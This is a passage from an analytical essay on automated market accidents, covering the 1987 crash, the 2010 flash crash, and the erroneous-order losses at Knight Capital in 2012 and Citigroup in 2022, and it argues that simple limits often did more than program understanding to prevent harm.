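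Foreign investors may have been reacting to the previous week's American declines, but that would still mean prices could collapse where few people used the rule. Roll found that countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls, although a comparison of 23 countries on one feature at a time is weak evidence. The size of a country's fall depended far more on how closely its market normally followed the world market. Roll's comparison is also better suited to explaining the size of the fall than its speed, because it covers the whole month, and most foreign markets kept falling after the American one had steadied.

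A second objection is that the insurers sold too little to cause the crash. Rubinstein and his fellow inventor Hayne Leland pointed out that their sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of American stocks, and asked how selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) argue that the effect of a sale depends instead on its size relative to normal trading, and that selling a given fraction of a day's volume moves prices more in a very active market than in a quiet one. The insurers sold $13.75 billion over four days, about two-thirds of a normal day's trading in stocks and futures together. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that this would lower prices by 12% to 17%, depending on the period used to measure normal conditions, compared with the actual fall of 32%.

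So even a model favourable to the Brady account leaves about half of the fall unexplained. It also relies on a bold extrapolation from orders for individual American stocks in 2001–05 to the whole market in 1987. Kyle had also worked on the commission's staff.

News and high prices probably explain some of the rest. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston considers the takeover bill, rising interest rates and the end of a speculative bubble as possible causes. But *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey of investors, conducted just after the crash, in which none of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions mentioned the bill. Most seemed to be reacting to the fall in prices itself. About half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. The bill could still have been a trigger,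 since it mattered most to a small group of takeover speculators, but the survey makes it unlikely that the news alone persuaded everyone else to sell.

The Dow stood above 2,500 before the crash and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 afterwards. Prices stayed low after the heavy selling ended, so portfolio insurance is a poor explanation for the lasting part of the fall. It explains much better how fast prices fell and how far they overshot.

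### Machines, rules or coupling

A crash like this doesn't require computers. In October 1929, lenders sold the shares of people who had borrowed to buy them, which lowered prices and led to more forced sales. Shiller observes that nobody needs a computer to know that selling stocks reduces risk. In his survey, 10.2% of institutions had some policy of selling after a loss, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Mutual funds had to sell in 1987 because their customers wanted their money back, and their sales affected the market in much the same way as portfolio insurance.

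Computers made portfolio insurance easier to use on a large scale and let traders sell whole baskets of stocks at once. Their failures also did harm. On Monday, the printers that delivered orders to some of the exchange's trading posts could not keep up, so orders went through late and at unexpected prices.

The rule was sensible for a single fund. Rubinstein reports that most programs kept their clients above the floor, though many did worse than expected. The rule became dangerous when so many funds followed it that their trades moved the prices they were reacting to. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as a case in which using a model undermined its assumptions, because the selling that the formulas called for helped cause the price jumps they assumed would not happen.

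The effect of coupling between the stock and futures markets is harder to judge, because there was trouble both when arbitrage linked them and when it broke down. Halting futures trading helped because it stopped much of the selling at its source. The exchanges later adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading under preset rules.

The people involved understood what a stock was and what a crash would mean, and many also understood portfolio insurance, but this did not reliably make the market safer. The traders who best understood what the insurers would have to do next added to the fall by selling ahead of them. Understanding helped when people also had a reason to protect the whole system, as the Federal Reserve did, and enough time to act. In 1987 they had the night between Monday's close and Tuesday's open.

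## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered much of the loss and closed 348 points down. This time nobody had a night to organise a response, because the steepest part of the fall lasted less than five minutes. It ended before most traders could work out whether the prices on their screens were real.

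Two American regulators investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The E-mini, the future on the S&P 500 index, trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC had its records within weeks. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, explains in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the stock records took three months because every stock exchange kept its data in its own format. The regulators could follow futures trading second by second, but they mostly had to reconstruct the stock market minute by minute.

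### The selling program

Investors already feared before the program started that Greece would default on its debts, and the euro began to fall sharply at about 1 p.m. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the bids in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 the mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company could have asked a broker to find buyers for the whole block, or had someone enter the orders by hand. Instead it used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a fixed rule. This one was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's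 trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Only two single-day sales in the E-mini had been at least this large in the previous 12 months, and the same company made one of them. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The two days differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but it does show that the market could absorb 75,000 contracts from one seller in a day.

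The missing safeguard could have been an instruction to stop selling if the price fell by 2% in five minutes. It would have been about as simple as the 9% rule and required no understanding of markets.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and at one point they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. As a group they rarely hold a net position of more than 3,000 or 4,000. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these contracts, competing with the program for the same buyers, and the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold stocks or SPY, the fund that holds the stocks in the S&P 500. SPY also fell by about 3%.

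Meanwhile the bids were disappearing. According to Berman, bids at all prices totalled about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 shortly after 2:45. Traders who watched only the best prices could easily have missed this, because the number of bids within about a tenth of a per cent of the current price had stayed stable for most of the day. The gap between the best bid and the best ask also gave little warning. Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of the exchange that it stayed at its minimum for most of the hour in which the crash happened.

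With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began reselling contracts to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. In the same few seconds the price fell another 1.7%, bringing the drop since 2:41 to more than 5%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The software was designed to prevent chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent at that day's prices. During a pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take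 place until an auction sets a new starting price.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, there were more buyers and fewer sellers. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The pause probably helped, because the price turned exactly then, after 13 minutes in which lower prices had not attracted enough buyers. Still, the low price might have brought buyers back without the pause.

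Nobody switched the program off, and it followed the same rule before and after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising fast. The program could therefore sell quickly without making prices fall, provided there were enough buyers. Prices moved differently after the pause because other traders were behaving differently.

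### How a volume target can speed itself up

The program's rule depended on how busy the market was, and its own sales made the market busier. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

Let *V*(*t*) be the number of contracts traded in minute *t*. The program then sells 0.09*V*(*t*) contracts in the next minute. Suppose that each of these contracts changes hands *m* times during that minute, counting the program's own sale, and that *B* is all the trading that has nothing to do with the program. Then

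*V*(*t* + 1) = *B* + 0.09*m* × *V*(*t*)

If 0.09*m* is less than 1, volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*). Once *m* exceeds about 11, volume grows without limit, because each round of selling generates a larger round in the next minute. Suppose *B* is 10,000 and the market trades 10,000 contracts in the minute before the program starts:

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Volume per minute settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
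|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 18,182 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 100,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | No limit | 11 minutes |

Other traders can therefore make the program sell several times faster just by reselling what they buy from it, even if they don't know it exists.

The regulators' account includes this kind of feedback. The program responded to rising volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. But runaway growth probably didn't happen. When *m* is 10 and volume has settled, the program's contracts make up nine-tenths of all trading. But high-frequency traders, who did the hot-potato trading, accounted for about a third of volume in the four minutes from 2:41 and about half in the last seconds, and some of their trades must have involved contracts from other sellers. More moderate feedback could still have shortened the sale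 considerably, and a faster sale was more dangerous with so few bids left.

### The collapse in individual stocks

The worst prices of the day came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally post bids and asks for stocks had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and the fall in the index triggered these pauses at about 2:45. People then had to decide whether to resume trading.

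Trading firms told the SEC in interviews that they had not known what was going on. The prices might have come from faulty data, which would make them unsafe to trade on, or they might have been right, in which case some terrible event might have happened that the firms hadn't heard about yet. The firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades afterwards. A firm that had bought a stock cheaply and sold it elsewhere might lose the purchase but still have to honour the sale. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their stocks.

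Sell orders kept coming in, including stop orders from small investors. Brokerage firms normally filled many small investors' orders themselves, but now they sent them to the exchanges, where there were fewer and fewer bids. In some stocks the only bids or offers left were stub quotes, which market makers posted at prices far from the market to meet their obligation to quote. An order to sell at the best available price could go through at a penny a share, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate about a stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40.

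The fall in Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, is harder to explain, because people were still buying and selling its shares in large numbers. The shares went from 23% down to 36% down in one minute, during which almost 500,000 of them changed hands. Berman was struck that buyers in the entire market could not come up with $25 million for shares in such a company at a 23% discount. Over the next five minutes the shares rose by more than 25%.

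The machines' lack of understanding doesn't explain this very well. Many people knew what Procter & Gamble was and could have guessed that its business had not lost a third of its value that afternoon. They lacked time to check, and confidence that a purchase would not be cancelled.

When the exchange paused trading in the E-mini, it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, so bids could build up before anyone traded again. In stocks, each firm paused by its own rule while the market stayed open, which removed bids but let sell orders through. A pause that protected one firm could make the market more dangerous for everyone else, much as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

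At first investigators suspected technical faults on the stock exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had briefly halted electronic trading in many individual stocks, other exchanges had stopped sending orders to one of its platforms, and some public price data had arrived late. But the firms that withdrew said these problems were not the main reason they did so, and the order records showed that bids for stocks became scarce after bids for the E-mini had. The firms had some incentive to make their withdrawal sound prudent, so the order records are the stronger evidence.

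### What the high-frequency traders did

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American advisers to small investors mainly blamed the day's volatility on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". The survey appears in slides for an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which said flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The version published in 2017 makes the narrower claim that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

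Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides and the time to the nearest second. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to do three things in the three days before the crash:

- trade at least ten contracts on one of the days
- finish the day with a net position averaging no more than 5% of the amount it had traded
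- keep its position very steady from minute to minute, typically within 0.5% of that amount

The paper calls the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, market makers. Because the test used only the three earlier days, an account could have behaved quite differently on 6 May and stayed in its group. If the test had included 6 May, the finding of unchanged behaviour would have been circular. The paper also cites a 2012 simulation of the E-mini market by Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues to support the way it groups traders, not as a test of what caused the crash.

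The main analysis relates the change in each group's holdings in each second to its existing holdings, the price change in that second, and the price changes in each of the previous 20 seconds. In ordinary times, when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible price change, a quarter of an index point), high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts in the same second. When it fell by a tick, they sold about as many. Market makers sold about 15 contracts on a rise and bought about 15 on a fall, which tends to steady the price.

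During the crash, the high-frequency traders' same-second response barely changed. The market makers' same-second response shrank from about 15 contracts to between one and two, and more of their reaction came in later seconds. But the market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause, whereas the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before it, as the price was falling steeply.

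The finding of no change is weaker than it sounds. The fall lasted about 800 seconds, and the equation explains only about 2% of the variation in the high-frequency traders' holdings. Based on the published margins of error, their same-second response could have changed by a third without the test detecting it. The researchers also avoid saying whether the trading moved the price or the reverse, since each affects the other within a second.

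High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and together with the market makers they never held more than 6,000. A seller with 75,000 contracts could rely on them for only a small part of the sale, even if all their programs worked perfectly. These limits were a sensible precaution for firms with no obligation to support the market.

High-frequency trading programs were also better informed than the selling program. On ordinary days, they made 34% of all purchases of contracts on offer, but 58% of the purchases that used up the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Just after the price rose, their share was 15%. So they were good at predicting price moves in the next second, which is a very narrow kind of functional understanding. It gave them no reason to hold contracts for longer when the price was falling, and it may have helped them sell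 ahead of slower traders.

Berman describes a similar pattern in the stock market, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded. About half of their orders supplied liquidity and half used it up. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, along with most of the market. Berman concludes that they joined the wave of selling rather than starting it.

### The exchange's objection

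The day after the full report came out, CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the report's emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the program ran (CME Group, 2010). In the steepest three and a half minutes, the program made less than 5% of the sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

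The first two figures are not very informative. Most of the day's 5.7 million contracts were traded when there was no crisis, and the rule kept the program's share to about 9% regardless of how much damage the program did.

A more useful comparison is between the program and investors who were building or reducing a position rather than trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers in this group sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts and buyers bought a net total of about 50,000, which left a gap of about 30,000. The program sold 35,000, so without it there would have been enough long-term buyers, assuming everyone else behaved the same way. That is a large assumption, because some of those buyers may have bought only because prices were falling.

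The 5% figure is a better objection, since it means that other traders made almost all the sales when prices fell fastest. The regulators accepted that the program's individual orders did not match every move in the price, but argued that the program changed what other traders did over several minutes. That is plausible, given what the high-frequency traders did with the contracts they had bought, but it is harder to prove than a direct effect. Nanex, a market data firm, went further than CME Group and argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

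If CME Group is right, more of the blame belongs to the traders who reacted to the 9% rule and less to the rule itself. Many of those traders were programs too, so automation would still be partly responsible. But the crash would look less like the failure of one crude program and more like one of Perrow's normal accidents.

### Fragmented markets

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation puts more weight on the links between markets. As Menkveld (2017) describes it, arbitrageurs usually connect a large seller to buyers in other markets by buying where the seller trades and reselling elsewhere. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and a sale that all the markets together could easily absorb may be far too large for one exchange.

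Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence is that prices for the same thing in different markets diverged just before the crash. The stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The order of events fits their theory, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, because panic among traders could have caused both. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they call the evidence "suggestive".

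The regulators' interviews also seem to conflict with this account, because firms that traded across markets said they were still buying the E-mini and selling SPY or stocks while prices plunged. But the regulators thought these firms could not, or would not, supply enough bids in the final seconds. Perhaps arbitrage passed the fall on to stocks at first and then became too weak to bring in enough outside buyers for the E-mini. Much the same happened on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

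Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues. This measure helped to explain which prices moved most. Funds that traded at stub quotes tended to have especially scattered trading.

On this explanation, the number of markets and how weakly they are linked matter more than how much any program understands. Better information would still have helped a program. Menkveld suggests watching the gap between prices in different markets as a sign that arbitrage is weakening, and a selling program could calculate that gap by subtracting one price from the other.

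### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao used a program that placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders saw them but could rarely fill them. The authorities alleged that on 6 May these orders at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell in the E-mini order book, and contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to a year of home detention.

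Fake sell orders could have contributed by making buyers think many more contracts were about to come onto the market. But Sarao's program stopped at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law but doesn't show that he caused the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin made the most detailed study of the question, examining the whole order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) concludes that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They find the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large, badly executed sale hit an already weak market, but attach strong warnings to any claim about causes. The regulators had used the full E-mini order book in 2010, and the summary of their report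 didn't mention a spoofer.

If Sarao had caused the crash, Searle could point to a human motive, and the crash would be closer to misuse than to an accident. Automation would still have played two roles, since one program placed the fake orders and others reacted to them. A program that reads the order book will treat a fake order as a real offer unless someone has written a test for fakes. People can be fooled too, and spoofing worked before computers did most of the trading, but people are slower to act on the fake orders.

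### Who lost money

The crash briefly wiped $862 billion off the value of American shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. Hardly any of this loss lasted. The main indices closed about 3% below the previous day, a smaller decline than they had shown just before the sudden plunge. For investors who didn't trade that afternoon, shares were worth about as much after the crash as before it.

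People who sold near the bottom lost money, as did the few who bought at absurdly high prices. That evening the exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator agreed to cancel all trades made at least 60% away from the stock's or fund's price at 2:40. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds, and many of those trades came from small investors.

The 60% cut-off left some large losses in place. Someone who sold Procter & Gamble shares at their lowest point got 36% less than the shares had been worth earlier in the day, but that fall was too small for the trade to be cancelled. Many traders complained to the regulators that the choice of 60% was not transparent, and warned that not knowing which trades would be cancelled had discouraged them from buying.

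The regulators' summary gives no total for these losses, but its figures allow a rough estimate for stocks. About two billion shares, worth $56 billion, changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00. More than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, which leaves fewer than 40 million at worse prices. At the average price of $28, those shares would have been worth about $1.1 billion, and the losses on them could be only part of that, even before the cancellations. This estimate excludes losses in futures and smaller losses on the other 98% of shares. Most of the money moved from one investor to another, since each seller's loss was some buyer's gain.

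The company that ran the program may have lost money in the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen find that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller who depends on the buyers in one market, and the company sold almost half of its contracts while the price was falling.

On the five-level scale, the event was a severe but short market disruption. It happened too fast for people to stop the fall, but its speed also meant that prices recovered before most margin payments came due. It therefore came less close to a systemic crisis than the crash of 1987.

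## Erroneous orders at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In the 2010 crash, so many programs were reacting to each other that it is hard to say how much harm any one of them did. Two other accidents are easier to trace because each began with orders that a single firm sent by mistake. Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012 after one of its programs kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The subsidiary lost $48 million.

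### How Knight's program lost count

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American-listed stocks. Many of its orders went to market through a program called SMARS, which took a customer's order (the parent) and sent out smaller child orders until it had bought or sold the full amount.

The fault dated back years, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares its child orders traded and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

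In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg but reused Power Peg's flag, the yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched it on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server without it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

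Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and Power Peg buys them 100 at a time. If it counts the shares it has bought, it sends ten child orders and stops. Without that count, it keeps sending child orders because it cannot represent that the customer's order is finished. Another part of Knight's system did record that the orders were filled, but it didn't send this information to SMARS.

### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

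The first signs of trouble were 97 automatic emails that Knight's system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is almost 1,500 trades a second, and nearly 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

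Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account holding them contained leftovers from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to any unfilled customer order. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

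Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. The new code was an obvious possible cause, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the reused flag now started it there too, which made the problem worse. The technicians knew a great deal about the system, but an error about one old function made their repair harmful.

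Knight's trades moved prices a lot. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

Knight's orders had nothing to do with news about the companies, so these price moves are clearer evidence than those of 2010 that orders alone can move a market. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks the firm bought heavily rose by about 4% during the 45-minute malfunction, and stocks it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, and large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week.

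The same price moves help explain how Knight lost so much while buying and selling similar amounts. Its purchases pushed prices up and its sales pushed them down, so it bought at high prices and sold at low ones. The final loss was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated the Citigroup accident and agree on what happened. The trader was selling European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order system let traders enter the size of a basket of shares either in dollars or in units of a share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

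The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's closing price from the previous day. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. The other fields showing the total on the same screen were correct.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which a trader could not override and which blocked any order for a single stock worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. The others came from soft limits, meant to make a trader reconsider. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without reading them. The soft limits covered orders above $50 million in one stock, orders above 30% of a stock's average daily trading, and baskets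 above $100 million.

The basket warning should have been the most useful, but the missing price had disabled part of that too. Instead of giving the total value of the basket, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The warning was also at the bottom of the list (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice*, 2024). Traders may have been used to dismissing such messages. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk told the firm that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

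A last confirmation box correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on reaching the trading system | $7 billion |
| Passed to an execution algorithm | $189 billion |
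| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's execution algorithm spread each order over the rest of the day, based on how much of the stock usually traded at each hour. Because it used past volume, its own sales could not speed it up, as they could with the program in the 2010 crash, which followed current volume. The algorithm performed as the firm expected, but it could not detect that the bank had never intended to sell $189 billion of shares.

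The people monitoring for such errors did not catch this one. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave. The desk covering for it, which was busy phoning around the firm and checking the news to find out why the market was falling, did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts. The team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

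The trader found the mistake almost by accident at 9:07, when they opened a risk report to check a colleague's entry for the client's trade. They expected the report to show an exposure of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed an exposure of $800 million in the other direction, and growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, just under 14 minutes after selling began.

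By then an index of large European companies outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. According to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes. It quickly recovered most of the loss. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but Citigroup confirmed that its trade was the cause, according to Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise (2022) in *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge*.

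Other firms' programs may have made the fall in the market larger, although the mistaken sale itself did not involve a chain of algorithms. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was all the algorithms and stop orders the mistake had triggered. Britain also had a public holiday that day, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual.

The FCA fined the subsidiary £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin (2024), fined another Citigroup company €12.975 million for lacking effective limits on its trading systems.

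### Why Knight nearly failed and Citigroup did not

People and software contributed to both accidents. Knight's error was in old code that a technician had mistakenly left on a server. At Citigroup, a trader made a typing error, and the software displayed a meaningless number that happened to look right. Both accidents fit Searle's view that an automated disaster will trace back to people. They also fit Carlsmith's expectation that switching off a simple program will work, though Knight took 45 minutes to switch its program off.

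No automatic control stopped the orders at Knight. The firm limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had. At Citigroup, hard limits stopped more than half of the basket, and other controls suspended most of the rest. The algorithm was also scheduled to sell slowly, which gave the trader time to find the error. In almost 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the orders it had received.

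Knight Capital could also afford to lose less than Citigroup. Its *Form 10-Q* (2012) reports equity (assets minus debts) of $1.497 billion at the end of June, including $365 million in cash. The accident cost Knight nearly a third of its equity, which was more than all of its cash. The unwanted positions were worth over four times its equity, so a further fall in their value could have put the company out of business. Citigroup's subsidiary lost about a tenth as much as Knight and belonged to one of the largest banks in the United States.

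Three online brokers stopped sending Knight orders for a time, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Knight also depended on short-term funding that lenders could have withdrawn within days. Knight Capital (2012) told its shareholders that the loss of confidence would have threatened its ability to continue operating. On 6 August, five days after the accident, a group of investors gave Knight $400 million in return for shares convertible into about 73% of the company. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

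Knight's accident nearly destroyed the firm but probably affected the market as a whole less than Citigroup's did. Knight's purchases and sales were similar in size, so they pushed some stocks up and others down, while Citigroup was only selling, and in 13 countries at once. On the five-level scale, Knight's accident was mainly a loss to one firm, though it disrupted trading in dozens of stocks, and Citigroup's was a brief disruption of a market.

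### Understanding or a simple limit

A program with functional understanding might well have stopped sending the erroneous orders at Knight. If SMARS had been able to predict how its orders would change the firm's holdings and compare the result with what customers wanted, it could have detected within seconds that it was buying shares no customer had ordered. But Power Peg's original count or a limit on the size of the position would also have been enough to stop the orders.

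Knight had already set such a limit. The account where the unwanted shares piled up was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the orders after about a second. Even if the block had taken a minute to work, the loss would have been about $10 million at the average rate. A $2 million limit might have interrupted legitimate business on some days, but a limit a hundred times higher would still have stopped the orders within a minute and a half.

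Citigroup and Knight could each have extended a safeguard that they already used elsewhere, without building a more intelligent program. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. In May 2022 the limit was $4 billion, and the same rule in London would have cancelled the entire order. In London, Citigroup already blocked orders sent straight to exchanges if they were larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading. Applying that rule to this order would also have cancelled all of it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies.

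Human understanding was a poor substitute for these limits. Anyone in finance knows that $196 billion is an absurd amount to sell in a morning, but Citigroup's trader clicked past the figure on the screen. Knight's technicians understood their system well enough to form a theory about the fault, but acting on it made things worse. A position limit doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault correctly, and it works just as well when people are busy or on leave.

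Understanding would be more useful for errors that a limit is too loose to catch. If the trader had entered $3.9 billion by mistake, the order would have been 67 times the intended amount but still below the New York limit. A program that understood the order's purpose could have flagged it, because offsetting a risk of about $1.1 billion doesn't require selling $3.9 billion of shares. A programmer could also write that comparison as a rule, but only after thinking of it, whereas a program with a good model of trading might catch mistakes that nobody had thought of.

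Knight's history suggests that even people capable of this kind of foresight rarely show it. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Limits also depend on people to choose sensible numbers and keep them up to date. Citigroup's hard limit of $2 billion for a single stock let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million each. Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders.

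Some firms leave checks out because each one slows an order down slightly. The Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people and firms in the industry and found that most trading firms that built their own systems used fewer checks for some strategies. Runaway programs were more common than its researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money had experienced at least one, as had every exchange. One firm had two, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

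A limit is also software and can fail. In January 2021 Citigroup's staff turned off a check they considered redundant, and a bug turned off several others with it, including one that blocked duplicate orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client's order for a single stock in May set off about 600 child orders a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no warnings because the bug had disabled the check that issued them. The stock exchange noticed the orders at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup had cancelled the parent order by 2:45. By then its system had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

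## Sudden price swings without an identified error: US Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

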